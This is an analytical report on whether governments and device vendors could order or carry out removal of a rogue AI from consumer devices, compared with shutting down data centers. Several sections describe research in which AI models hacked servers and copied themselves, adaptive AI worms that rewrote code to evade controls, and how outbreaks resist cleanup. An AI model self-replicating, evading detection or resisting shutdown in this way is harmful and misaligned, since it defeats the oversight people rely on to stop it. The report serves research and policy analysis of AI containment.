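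The order allowed Apple to make the software work only on that phone, much as it already ties each iOS installation to one chip. Apple still objected that the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, by its own estimate, and that it expected many more such orders. The Manhattan district attorney alone had 175 locked iPhones. Apple also argued that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech.

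The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions. In 1977, the Supreme Court upheld an order under this law that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. Apple replied that the phone company had only lent the FBI its existing equipment, whereas Apple would have to create a dangerous new tool.

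No appeals court ruled on the dispute. The day before a hearing in March, the Justice Department reported that someone had shown the FBI another way into the phone, and the department dropped the case a week later. A magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request about a drug dealer's iPhone, but that ruling didn't bind other courts. The government dropped its appeal in that case after somebody supplied the passcode. It is still unclear whether a US court can make a vendor write and sign software against its will.

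An order to remove a rogue AI would raise fewer objections, because a malware rule doesn't weaken anyone's security and Microsoft writes such rules every day. But a court can use the All Writs Act only in a case already before it, such as an application for a search warrant. A president couldn't use it to give Microsoft orders directly.

### Warrants to clean private computers

The FBI can also get a warrant to clean computers itself. Until December 2016, a federal judge could usually authorize a search only within one of the country's 94 judicial districts. A rule change that month let one judge authorize remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts.

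In April 2021, a judge in Texas let the FBI delete backdoors that hackers had left on hundreds of email servers running Microsoft Exchange. The FBI didn't tell the owners beforehand. It deleted one group's backdoors but didn't install Microsoft's fix or look for other malware, so the servers could have been vulnerable to other attackers. The FBI later needed nine warrants to remove the PlugX spyware between August 2024 and January 2025, since each warrant lasts at most 14 days.

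The rule allows agents to search computers and to seize or copy data, and the Justice Department treats deleting malware as a seizure. Nobody seems to have tested that reading on appeal, perhaps because few owners object to having malware removed. A warrant gives the FBI the legal right to enter a computer, but the FBI still needs a technical way in. If it needed Microsoft's help and Microsoft refused, they would face the question the San Bernardino case left open, which is whether a court can compel a company to help investigators get into a device.

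### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is intended for demands like the FBI's. It lets the government give a company a *technical capability notice*, which requires the company to keep the ability to help with surveillance warrants. A current or former senior judge has to approve the notice, and the company is not allowed to reveal it.

In February 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a demand about iCloud, its online storage service. iCloud's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to. Later that month, Apple announced it was withdrawing the feature in Britain. It couldn't switch the feature off remotely for people who already had it, so it told them they would eventually have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts.

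The notice reportedly covered users everywhere, and the US government objected. President Trump compared it to "something that you hear about with China". The UK government then withdrew it and issued another for "British users", according to press reports collected in Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. Privacy International, which is suing the UK government over such notices, points out that the public doesn't know whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. The tribunal refused to release the terms of any revised notice, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

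Apple's first legal challenge ended in October 2025 because of the "change in circumstances". In August 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Apple had gone back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. On November 19, three of the tribunal's judges confirmed that the notice existed, 21 months after the first press report (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). They haven't yet decided whether it is lawful, and a hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

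A government spokesperson told Martin that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Andrew Dwyer, who teaches information security at Royal Holloway, University of London, argued that a notice that can take an encryption service away from millions of people doesn't deserve the same secrecy as a live police operation.

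The British notice is about reading data and would be poorly suited to deleting a rogue AI. The 2016 act also covers hacking warrants, which companies may have to help carry out, but those warrants are for obtaining information. Still, the case shows that a government can secretly press a vendor into changing its product for a whole country, and that the courts may need years to review the government's action.

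### Whether any law allows an emergency order

No law in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to let a government order an emergency update or removal on every device, but several laws allow narrower measures.

The US law against TikTok, which took effect on January 19, 2025, made it illegal for app stores to distribute or update the app while its Chinese owner kept control. The penalty was $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores but left it on people's phones, because the law didn't require them to delete it. They put it back in February, after the Trump administration promised not to enforce the law.

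In 2024, the US Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to ban Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, from selling to Americans or sending them updates. Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky used its update channel to replace its program with another company's antivirus, UltraAV, although the order didn't require it to remove the program from anyone's PC. Some customers found UltraAV on their PCs without having agreed to it.

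A court has at least once told a company to disable equipment in people's homes. In 2006, a federal judge in Texas found that EchoStar's television recorders infringed a TiVo patent and ordered EchoStar to turn off recording on most of the units its customers already had. An appeals court put the order on hold, EchoStar sent out redesigned software, and the companies settled in 2011 for $500 million. A judge would find it harder to justify such an order against Microsoft if an AI had broken into Windows PCs, because EchoStar had itself broken the law and Microsoft would not have.

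Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 comes closer to a general power. It lets the authorities require technology companies to install software or remove protections to help investigate serious crimes or protect national security. They may not use it to make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products. Legislators had individual suspects in mind, though someone could argue that the law's terms also cover deleting a rogue AI from Australian computers.

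In the EU, the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act are due to apply from December 11, 2027. Regulators will then be able to order a manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall a product that poses a significant cybersecurity risk. This power would suit a case where a rogue AI spread through a flaw in a phone's software, but would fit less well if the software worked as intended and the owner had been tricked into installing the AI.

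Since no law quite fits, a government facing an emergency would probably ask the vendors to act voluntarily. Samsung did something similar in 2016, when it agreed with the US product safety regulator to recall the Galaxy Note 7 after some of the phones caught fire. By December, US customers had returned about 93 percent of the recalled phones, and Samsung prepared an update to stop the rest from charging. Verizon, the mobile carrier, at first refused to deliver the update because people without another phone might not be able to call for help over the holidays, but it did so in January. The objection was reasonable and the delay was only a few weeks, but a similar delay could matter much more if the problem were spreading by itself.

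### Competition law and the right to refuse updates

The EU's Digital Markets Act limits how far vendors can use their control over devices against competitors. Since March 2024, Apple has had to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU. It may still take security measures against apps from those stores, but the measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and Apple must justify them.

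Epic Games benefited from this almost immediately. In early March 2024, Apple closed the developer account Epic needed to open its own store in Europe, saying it didn't trust Epic to keep its promises. The European Commission asked Apple for an explanation, and Apple restored the account within days. A rogue AI doesn't have Epic's standing, so the act probably wouldn't stop Apple from blocking one. It might stop Apple from using the danger of rogue AI as a reason to block every runner except its own.

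The court order that Epic won against Google has also required Google, since July 22, 2026, to offer its American app listings to rival Android stores. Stores must sign up through a Google program called Play Catalog Access. A customer can find an app in a rival store, but Google Play completes the download, so for these apps at least, more competition among stores hasn't reduced Google's ability to check what people install.

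The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security fixes for at least five years in most cases and, where technically feasible, to offer them separately from new features. That would make it harder for Apple to offer security fixes only as part of a new iOS version, as it did for many iPhone owners in December 2025 with iOS 26. The act also makes automatic security updates the default where appropriate, but gives owners a clear way to opt out. Apple would therefore have trouble removing the option to refuse updates on new phones in Europe, which AppleInsider thought it might do.

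### Apps that Apple removed under government pressure

During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, people used an app called HKmap.live to report where police were. Apple first rejected the app, then approved it in early October. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, accused Apple of helping rioters, and Apple delisted the app within days. Apple said the Hong Kong police had confirmed that people were using it to ambush officers. The app's supporters replied that many residents used it to avoid trouble. The website and the Android version kept working.

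Apple made a similar decision in the United States on October 2, 2025, when it removed ICEBlock, an app with more than a million users that let people report sightings of immigration agents. Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the Justice Department had demanded the removal and that Apple had complied the same day. Apple cited information from law enforcement that people could use the app to harm officers. Google took down similar apps, though it said the department hadn't contacted it. ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued the government that December, arguing that officials had violated the right to free speech by pressuring Apple.

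In both cases, Apple only delisted the app, so people who already had it could keep using it. Apple had the technical means to disable the installed copies too, but it apparently chose not to, or nobody asked. A government that wanted those copies disabled could call such an app malware and ask vendors to treat it like spyware. If vendors built a faster way to remove a rogue AI from every phone, officials could ask them to use it against protest apps too, and outsiders would have difficulty knowing whether they had.

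### Who should have the last word over a device

Critics of vendor control argue that someone who buys a device should decide what it runs. Humphries, in *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, gives examples of companies that disabled or altered products that people had already bought. Spotify discontinued its $90 Car Thing, a music player for cars, five months after launch and later disabled every unit. Nest bought the maker of Revolv, a $299 smart-home hub, and shut down the online service the hub depended on. Samsung used a software update to put advertisements on customers' refrigerators.

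Humphries accepts that companies can't support products forever. He proposes that when support ends, they let the device work locally, publish what others need to write replacement software, or transfer control to someone the owner chooses. Companies have objected that replacement software is too hard to make. Humphries tested this on Apple's discontinued AirPort routers. Using OpenAI's Codex, he worked out the undocumented protocol that controls them and built a program that managed six router models. He estimates that someone repeating the work would need four or five days, compared with months by hand.

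Buyers have occasionally won some of this control through lawsuits. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to publish the book. A student who lost the use of his notes sued. In the settlement, Amazon promised not to delete books from American customers' Kindles except in certain cases, such as when a court or regulator ordered it to.

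The case for central control is that most people don't have the time or knowledge to secure their own devices, and an infected device can harm strangers. Many of the people whose Macs still had Zoom's vulnerable web server in 2019 didn't know it was there until Apple removed it. The owners of the TV boxes in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet had no vendor that could do the same, and criminals used their internet connections to hide other crimes. Even in Humphries's careful experiments, some of his routers began advertising poorly secured Wi-Fi networks.

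This is a strong argument for making protection the default, but a weaker one against letting determined owners turn it off, since most people never will. The more serious problem is that malware can change settings as if it were the owner, as the Android version of UltraMob did when it switched off Play Protect. Apple has partly solved this on recent Macs, where lowering the startup security settings requires holding down the power button and entering a password in a separate recovery system. Software can't press the button, though the owner might be persuaded to. If other vendors did the same, owners could still turn protection off without every program on the device being able to do so.

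Vendors would lose little of their power to send system updates if control of old devices passed to the owners, because the vendors have already stopped updating those devices. Google would lose more, since it can still delete apps from Android phones that it no longer patches.

### Who would have to agree to a worldwide action

Apple, Google and Microsoft are American companies, so US courts and officials can put pressure on them, but most of their customers live outside the US. A foreign government might accept Microsoft's ordinary malware rules but treat a removal ordered by the US government as an intrusion. When the French company Sekoia gained control of a server used by the PlugX malware, it saw infected computers in more than 170 countries. Sekoia let each government decide whether to have the computers in its country cleaned, and most never asked for this.

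Political disputes can also reduce a vendor's reach. In May 2019, the United States restricted exports to Huawei, which stopped Google from supplying its apps and services for Huawei's new phones. The restrictions were meant to protect American security, but they also left Google unable to scan those phones for malware or remove it.

In China, the government has more say over consumer devices than any American vendor. In April 2024, Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese app store on the government's orders. Chinese manufacturers control most of the country's other phones, and a 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work. The government could probably get those manufacturers to send out a removal command within days. It could also block the American companies' update servers at the border if it didn't trust their updates.

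Very few people would have to agree to a narrow removal outside China. Apple could decide for iPhones and Macs. Microsoft could decide for Windows PCs, as it did when it removed the Tor service that Sefnit had installed. Google could decide about apps on phones with Play Protect, but it would need the cooperation of Samsung, Xiaomi and other manufacturers to change the kernel. On Linux, a removal would depend on distributors shipping an update and users choosing to install it.

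Harsher measures would need much wider agreement. Disabling graphics cards on a hundred million PCs for a week, for example, would cost hospitals and businesses money, and the vendors would want legal protection first, at least from the United States and the EU. They would also need Nvidia's help, and China's consent if the measure was to work there. The US or Chinese government might suspect that the other had built the AI or was exaggerating the danger to get control of its rival's computers. Resolving those suspicions could take longer than Microsoft would need to write the update.

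## AI systems that run and spread on consumer devices

There seems to be no public report of an AI model copying itself across strangers' computers on its own, so no government has yet had to ask Microsoft or anyone else to remove one. In 2026, three research teams tested parts of the copying process in laboratories.

To spread, an AI has to break into another machine, copy its parameters there, install a program that can run them, and start the new copy on the same task. It also needs a harness, software that lets the model run commands and records what it has tried. Each team made some of these steps easier than they would be on real networks.

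### Copying a model from server to server

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told models to break into a particular server and set up a working copy of a model on it. Palisade had planted a single security flaw, fairly easy to exploit, in the server's web application, and the server had no defenses. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best success rate at hacking a computer and installing a copy of a language model on it rose from 6 percent to 81 percent in less than a year. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36. Because Claude's parameters aren't public, both models installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese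 company Alibaba, instead of copying themselves.

Qwen models copied themselves, though less reliably. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, a version with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts (33 percent), and one with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 19 percent. The larger model refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it copied itself in only about 7 percent of all its runs. But refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who has the parameters can retrain it to stop refusing.

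The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It started the 27-billion-parameter model on a rented server in Canada and left it alone. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy broke into one in Finland, and the copy there broke into one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers ended the experiment.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the results might look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, another expert argued that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. According to the article, moving hundreds of gigabytes would create suspicious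 traffic.

File size would slow an AI's spread between homes. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. The 27-billion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would take about an hour and a half. But an AI doesn't have to upload anything if its parameters are already public. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent decided to download the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, though nobody had suggested this.

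Apple, Google and Microsoft could have done almost nothing about the chain of servers. The machines ran Linux, and the flaws were in web applications that none of the three companies had written. The businesses that rented out the servers could have switched them off. In a home version of the experiment, the smaller Qwen model, at 4 bits per parameter, would fit on an RTX 5090 graphics card in a Windows gaming PC. Microsoft could then use Defender and its monthly updates to respond. Palisade ran the model on data center processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, so nobody knows how well it would have done on a gaming PC.

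Air and colleagues expect that the hardest step outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have suitable graphics processors and that the model can break into. In the laboratory, they gave their models the target's name.

### A worm that plans each attack

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws those attacks use stops them. WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier, and computers with the fix were safe.

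*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm without fixed attacks. It used an open-weight model from 2025 to examine each machine, look for a weakness and plan a way in. Researchers from the University of Toronto and other institutions ran it 15 times, for seven days each and without human help, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that stood in for a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network.

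The worm often failed at individual attacks, usually because the model wrote faulty code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, combined its success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and copying itself, and estimated that a full attack worked about 37 percent of the time. The worm still spread because, after one copy stopped attacking a machine, another could try a different approach the next day.

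The design also let devices too weak to run the model, such as smart-home cameras, help spread the worm. A copy on a machine without a graphics processor sent its queries to a copy on a machine that had one, and switched to another if that machine went offline. In the main experiment, however, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own processors. In a separate test, the worm successfully installed the model on a newly captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

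Security updates would have stopped some of these attacks but not all. The researchers gave three machines flaws that had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read published descriptions of the flaws and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Vendors' announcements of fixes could help such a worm in the same way. Other machines had weak passwords or bad settings, which an update usually doesn't correct. The headline of Page (2026), *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, refers to this problem.

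Microsoft could have updated the test network's newer Windows servers, and Defender might have found the worm on them. The researchers installed no antivirus program and deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide, so the experiment can't show whether Defender would have stopped it. Some of the machines imitated Windows Server 2008 R2, for which Microsoft ended normal support in 2020. The Linux machines would have depended on their distributors and administrators. The network had no iPhones, Macs or Android phones, the devices over which Apple and Google have the most control.

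Cleaning one machine at a time would also have been risky because, according to Guan and colleagues, surviving copies could break into a cleaned machine again. The worm rewrote its own code a few times to get around security controls, and such rewriting could also help it evade detection rules.

### Small models on cheap TV boxes

Palisade and the Toronto team both used processors that cost thousands of dollars. Anthropic asked whether an AI could manage with the cheapest hardware in people's homes. On October 12, it reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) that small models might be months away from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes.

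Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that Anthropic bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each and ran Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, across them. The model's 26 billion parameters take up 13 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, too much for any one box's 4 gigabytes of memory. Each box therefore ran one piece of the model.

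The boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens per second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 21 minutes, and an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to break into a device and set itself up would take about three days. The researchers had connected the boxes themselves, so the test showed only that such devices can run a fairly capable model once somebody has installed it.

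Anthropic tested whether a worm could spread in a separate experiment, using eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The worm started on one computer, with instructions to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model to complete every step, but it is too large to run on the TV boxes.

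Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware that Anthropic tried. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting themselves up rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

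None of the models Anthropic tested was both capable enough to spread by itself and small enough to run on cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, now less than a month away, if they kept improving at their past rate. Even if the projection is right, small models would match it on a test that the researchers had made much easier.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, made that objection. He wrote on X that Anthropic's own software had launched the worm, that its instructions were to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, adding that it still didn't support the headline. The researchers acknowledged much of this. They called their results an upper bound because of the missing passwords and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

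Kurtzer is right that the test skipped the break-in, but that step may not stay difficult for long, at least for larger models. Two weeks earlier, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model could build working attacks on its own. GLM-5.3 is probably much too big to run on a TV box. But a small model wouldn't always need to break in, because some of these boxes are insecure from the start, like those in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet.

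Saxton's own experiment shows roughly what a single cheap device can do today. He put a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that runs some of his home's lights and heating. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices. The model followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

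Google would have had little power over the TV boxes Anthropic emulated, because off-brand boxes usually come without Play Protect. On a certified Android phone or television, Google could block a worm that came as an app. But this worm entered the emulated devices through an open debugging connection, which ordinary phones keep closed unless the owner enables it. Google would therefore often be unable to clean the devices this worm could enter most easily.

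Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, called the threat of self-replicating AI less novel than it seems. Ordinary botnets already run on neglected devices for years. An AI could make such a botnet more adaptable by working out how to use kinds of device that the botnet's makers had never seen.

### Whether an AI would try to spread

People told the models to spread in all three experiments, so the results measure ability and provide little evidence of whether an AI would do the same without instructions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by late 2025, according to Air and colleagues. Over the previous two years, models' success rate on the institute's tests of the necessary skills had risen from 5 to 60 percent.

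A rogue AI doesn't need a motive of its own. A criminal, for example, could release a worm like Toronto's to steal passwords and have no way to recall it. The worm would be a rogue AI in the sense used here, even though it was still doing what the criminal had told it to do.

People have cleaned up malware on millions of computers before, so a rogue AI that copied itself to thousands of computers would not necessarily be impossible to shut down. The difficulty depends less on the number of copies at any one time than on how quickly new copies appear compared with how quickly people remove old ones. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, gave the number of copies more weight when he told the *Guardian* that the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

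### Why infections can return after a cleanup

Zhou and Freeman expected a worm built on small models to double in days. If it doubled every three days, the number of infected devices would grow by 26 percent a day, and keeping that number level would require cleaning about 21 percent of them every day. A single cleanup would delay the worm only briefly. If vendors cleaned 690,000 of a million infected computers and then stopped, the remaining 310,000 would grow back to a million in about five days.

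Palisade published a simulator for exploring a worst-case outbreak, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. A much simpler model is enough to show what happens when vendors can reach some devices but not others. The numbers below are invented, and the spread is deliberately far slower than Anthropic's estimate.

Suppose an AI has infected a million devices. Vendors can reach 800,000 of them and can't reach the other 200,000. Every week:

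- each 100 infected devices infect 20 more, of which vendors can reach 16;
- vendors clean half of the infected devices they can reach;
- 2 percent of the infected devices they can't reach drop out, because their owners unplug, wipe or replace them.

If *R* is the number of infected devices that vendors can reach and *U* the number they can't, the totals after one week are:

new *R* = *R* − 0.5*R* + 0.16(*R* + *U*)

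new *U* = *U* − 0.02*U* + 0.04(*R* + *U*)

In the first week, vendors clean 400,000 devices and the AI infects 160,000 others that they can reach, which leaves 560,000. Among the devices they can't reach, 4,000 drop out and the AI adds 40,000, which leaves 236,000. Repeating the calculation gives these results:

| Weeks since cleanup began | Infected, within reach | Infected, out of reach | Total |
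|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 407,000 | 263,000 | 670,000 |
| 4 | 251,000 | 303,000 | 554,000 |
| 6 | 192,000 | 334,000 | 526,000 |
| 12 | 182,000 | 421,000 | 603,000 |

The number of infected devices out of the vendors' reach rises throughout the cleanup. The total still falls by almost half in the first six weeks, and the vendors' own figures show a 76 percent drop, so the cleanup appears to be working. From the seventh week the total rises too. If the vendors stopped after six weeks, believing the cleanup had worked, and only 2 percent of infected devices everywhere then dropped out each week, the total would pass a million again within four weeks.

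Infections last much longer on devices that vendors can't reach. A device that vendors can reach stays infected for two weeks on average and infects 0.4 others in that time. One they can't reach stays infected for 50 weeks and infects 10 others. Two of those 10 are also beyond vendors' reach, so the number of infected devices in that group grows. The other eight infections keep returning the AI to devices that vendors have cleaned.

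More generally, let *s* be the number of devices that each infected device infects per week, *p* the share of those that vendors can reach, and *r* and *u* the shares of infected devices removed each week within and out of reach. The average number of new infections from each new infection is then:

*s* × (*p*/*r* + (1 − *p*)/*u*)

Infections eventually grow if the result is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Here the result is 0.2 × (0.8/0.5 + 0.2/0.02), or 2.32.

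#### What would change the outcome

Faster cleaning by the vendors would help little. If every week they cleaned all the infected devices they could reach, instead of half of them, the result would fall only from 2.32 to 2.16, and long-run growth in infections would fall from about 3.7 percent a week to about 2.7 percent.

Removing 10 percent of the out-of-reach devices each week instead of 2 percent would lower the result to 0.72, and infections would eventually shrink by about 4 percent a week. Apple, Google and Microsoft couldn't do this, but internet providers might by disconnecting infected customers, or a government might by persuading people to unplug old TV boxes.

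Vendors could also send updates that close the holes the AI uses, so that it couldn't reinfect cleaned devices. If the updates worked perfectly, the AI would disappear from every device the vendors can reach. It would still grow by 2 percent a week on the others, or faster if it aimed at them the attacks that would otherwise fail on updated devices. It could also keep looking for new holes in the updated devices, and the Toronto worm's success with recently published flaws suggests it might find some on devices that got the next fix late.

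The model assumes that the AI never runs out of new devices to infect, whereas a real outbreak would slow down as it used up the vulnerable ones. It also assumes that somebody has already recognized the AI and written a rule that detects it, which could take months if the AI did little to attract attention.

It also counts a TV box and a gaming PC as one device each. An AI left with only TV boxes might take days to plan each attack, whereas a few Linux computers with good graphics cards could plan attacks for thousands of weaker devices.

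## Vendor control compared with control of data centers

An AI running on ten thousand processors in one data center would be much easier to stop than one running on ten thousand home computers, because the company that operates the data center can switch off all its processors. Most of the computing power that a large AI needs is also in data centers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance.

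### How an operator can stop an AI

A large data center is hard to hide. It can use as much electricity as a city, and its owner needs building permits, a grid connection and thousands of chips from a few suppliers. As a result, a government that wants to shut one down usually knows whom to contact.

The operator's most precise tool is its control of accounts. Customers of a cloud company usually log in and have the company's software start their programs, so the company can stop everything under one account without affecting anyone else. It can also freeze a program and save the contents of its memory for investigators.

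If that fails, technicians can disconnect a group of servers from the network. An AI on those servers could keep computing, but it couldn't send instructions or copies of itself anywhere. To stop the computing too, somebody has to cut the grid supply and shut down the data center's batteries and diesel generators, which often have fuel for a day or more.

An AI that had taken over the operator's management software could make this harder. It might open new accounts as fast as the operator closed old ones, or make a running server appear to be off. The operator could still unplug cables and open circuit breakers by hand, but other customers on the same machines would lose service.

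The AI might also have copied itself elsewhere first. Barnett puts the parameters of the top open-weight models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and points out that ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model on different chips. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

### The US order against Claude Fable in June 2026

A recent case gives some idea of how fast control over accounts can work. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls in a letter to the company.

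The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that included foreigners in the United States, even its own employees. The letter didn't order a shutdown as such, but Anthropic cut off everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

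Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported Lutnick's stated concern that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get the models. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding was minor but complied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the dispute over whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

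Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Its status page announced the suspension at 8:50 p.m., according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison still had access at 9:01, and ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the script got its last reply just before 9:58 and an error message at 9:59. For him at least, the shutdown came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* suggests that officials wanted a faster shutdown.

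Other companies also sold access to the models. Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

The government could also restore access selectively. On June 26 it let a list of organizations use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

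After receiving one letter, Anthropic withdrew a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It did so within five hours and without affecting its other models. No vendor could withdraw a program from home computers so completely. But the order tested only control over accounts, with a company that cooperated and a model that did not resist. If a rogue copy had been running inside Anthropic's own systems, blocking customers would not have stopped it, and engineers would have had to find it and shut it down.

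The order also worked only because Anthropic and its partners held the parameters on their own servers. The finding that alarmed the government included one demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a series of open-weight models by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Even if Lutnick had also written to Moonshot, people who had already downloaded a Kimi model would still have had it.

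### The two kinds of control side by side

The table compares what an operator can do in its own data center with what Apple, Google and Microsoft can do on devices that belong to other people.

| | Operator of a data center | Vendors of consumer devices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the AI | Few sites, with known operators, but the AI may look like any customer's program | Needs a sample and a detection rule, which scanners can then check on a billion devices |
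| Speed | Minutes to hours | Minutes to days for a malware rule, weeks or months for a system update |
| Completeness | Every machine at the site | Only reachable devices on which the rule works |
| Precision | One account or one group of servers | One program, if the AI's copies share something that lawful software lacks |
| Side effects | Other customers lose service if the operator cuts the network or power | Few with a good rule, but a bad one can crash millions of PCs |
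| Reversibility | The operator restores access or power | The vendor can withdraw a rule, but owners may have to recover files or repair PCs that won't start |
| Proof of success | Inspectors can confirm that the machines are off, but not that no copy left | Reports leave out the devices that the vendor couldn't reach |
| Resistance to an adversary | Switches and cables work even if the AI controls the software | The AI can disable the scanner, change its files or move to other devices |

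The operator does better on most of these points. The difference in speed is smaller than it looks, since Microsoft can send out a malware rule faster than Anthropic withdrew Fable. Once somebody has a sample, the AI may even be easier to find on consumer devices, because Defender scans files and programs on home PCs every day, while a cloud company doesn't normally scan its customers' private ones.

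Vendors do worst at proving that they have succeeded. An inspector can walk through a data center and count the servers that are off, but Microsoft would have to rely on sampling for home computers. If it examined a random sample of PCs and found no infections, it could be 95 percent confident that the infected share was below about 3 divided by the sample size. To conclude with the same confidence that fewer than 1,000 of the 1.6 billion active Windows devices were infected, it would need to examine about 4.8 million and find no infections.

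Defender scans many more PCs than that, but they aren't a random sample. It can't scan a PC if the AI has turned it off, and it would miss any copy of the AI that its detection rule didn't match. Microsoft could therefore find no infections while thousands of PCs were still infected.

### What researchers have proposed

In November 2024, METR, a group that evaluates the abilities of AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It considered AI agents that earned money, bought computing power and hid in many small clusters, and it found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying to large numbers. Barnett cites it for the idea that these agents might copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Later research on stopping such agents has mostly overlooked the companies that supply the software on people's devices.

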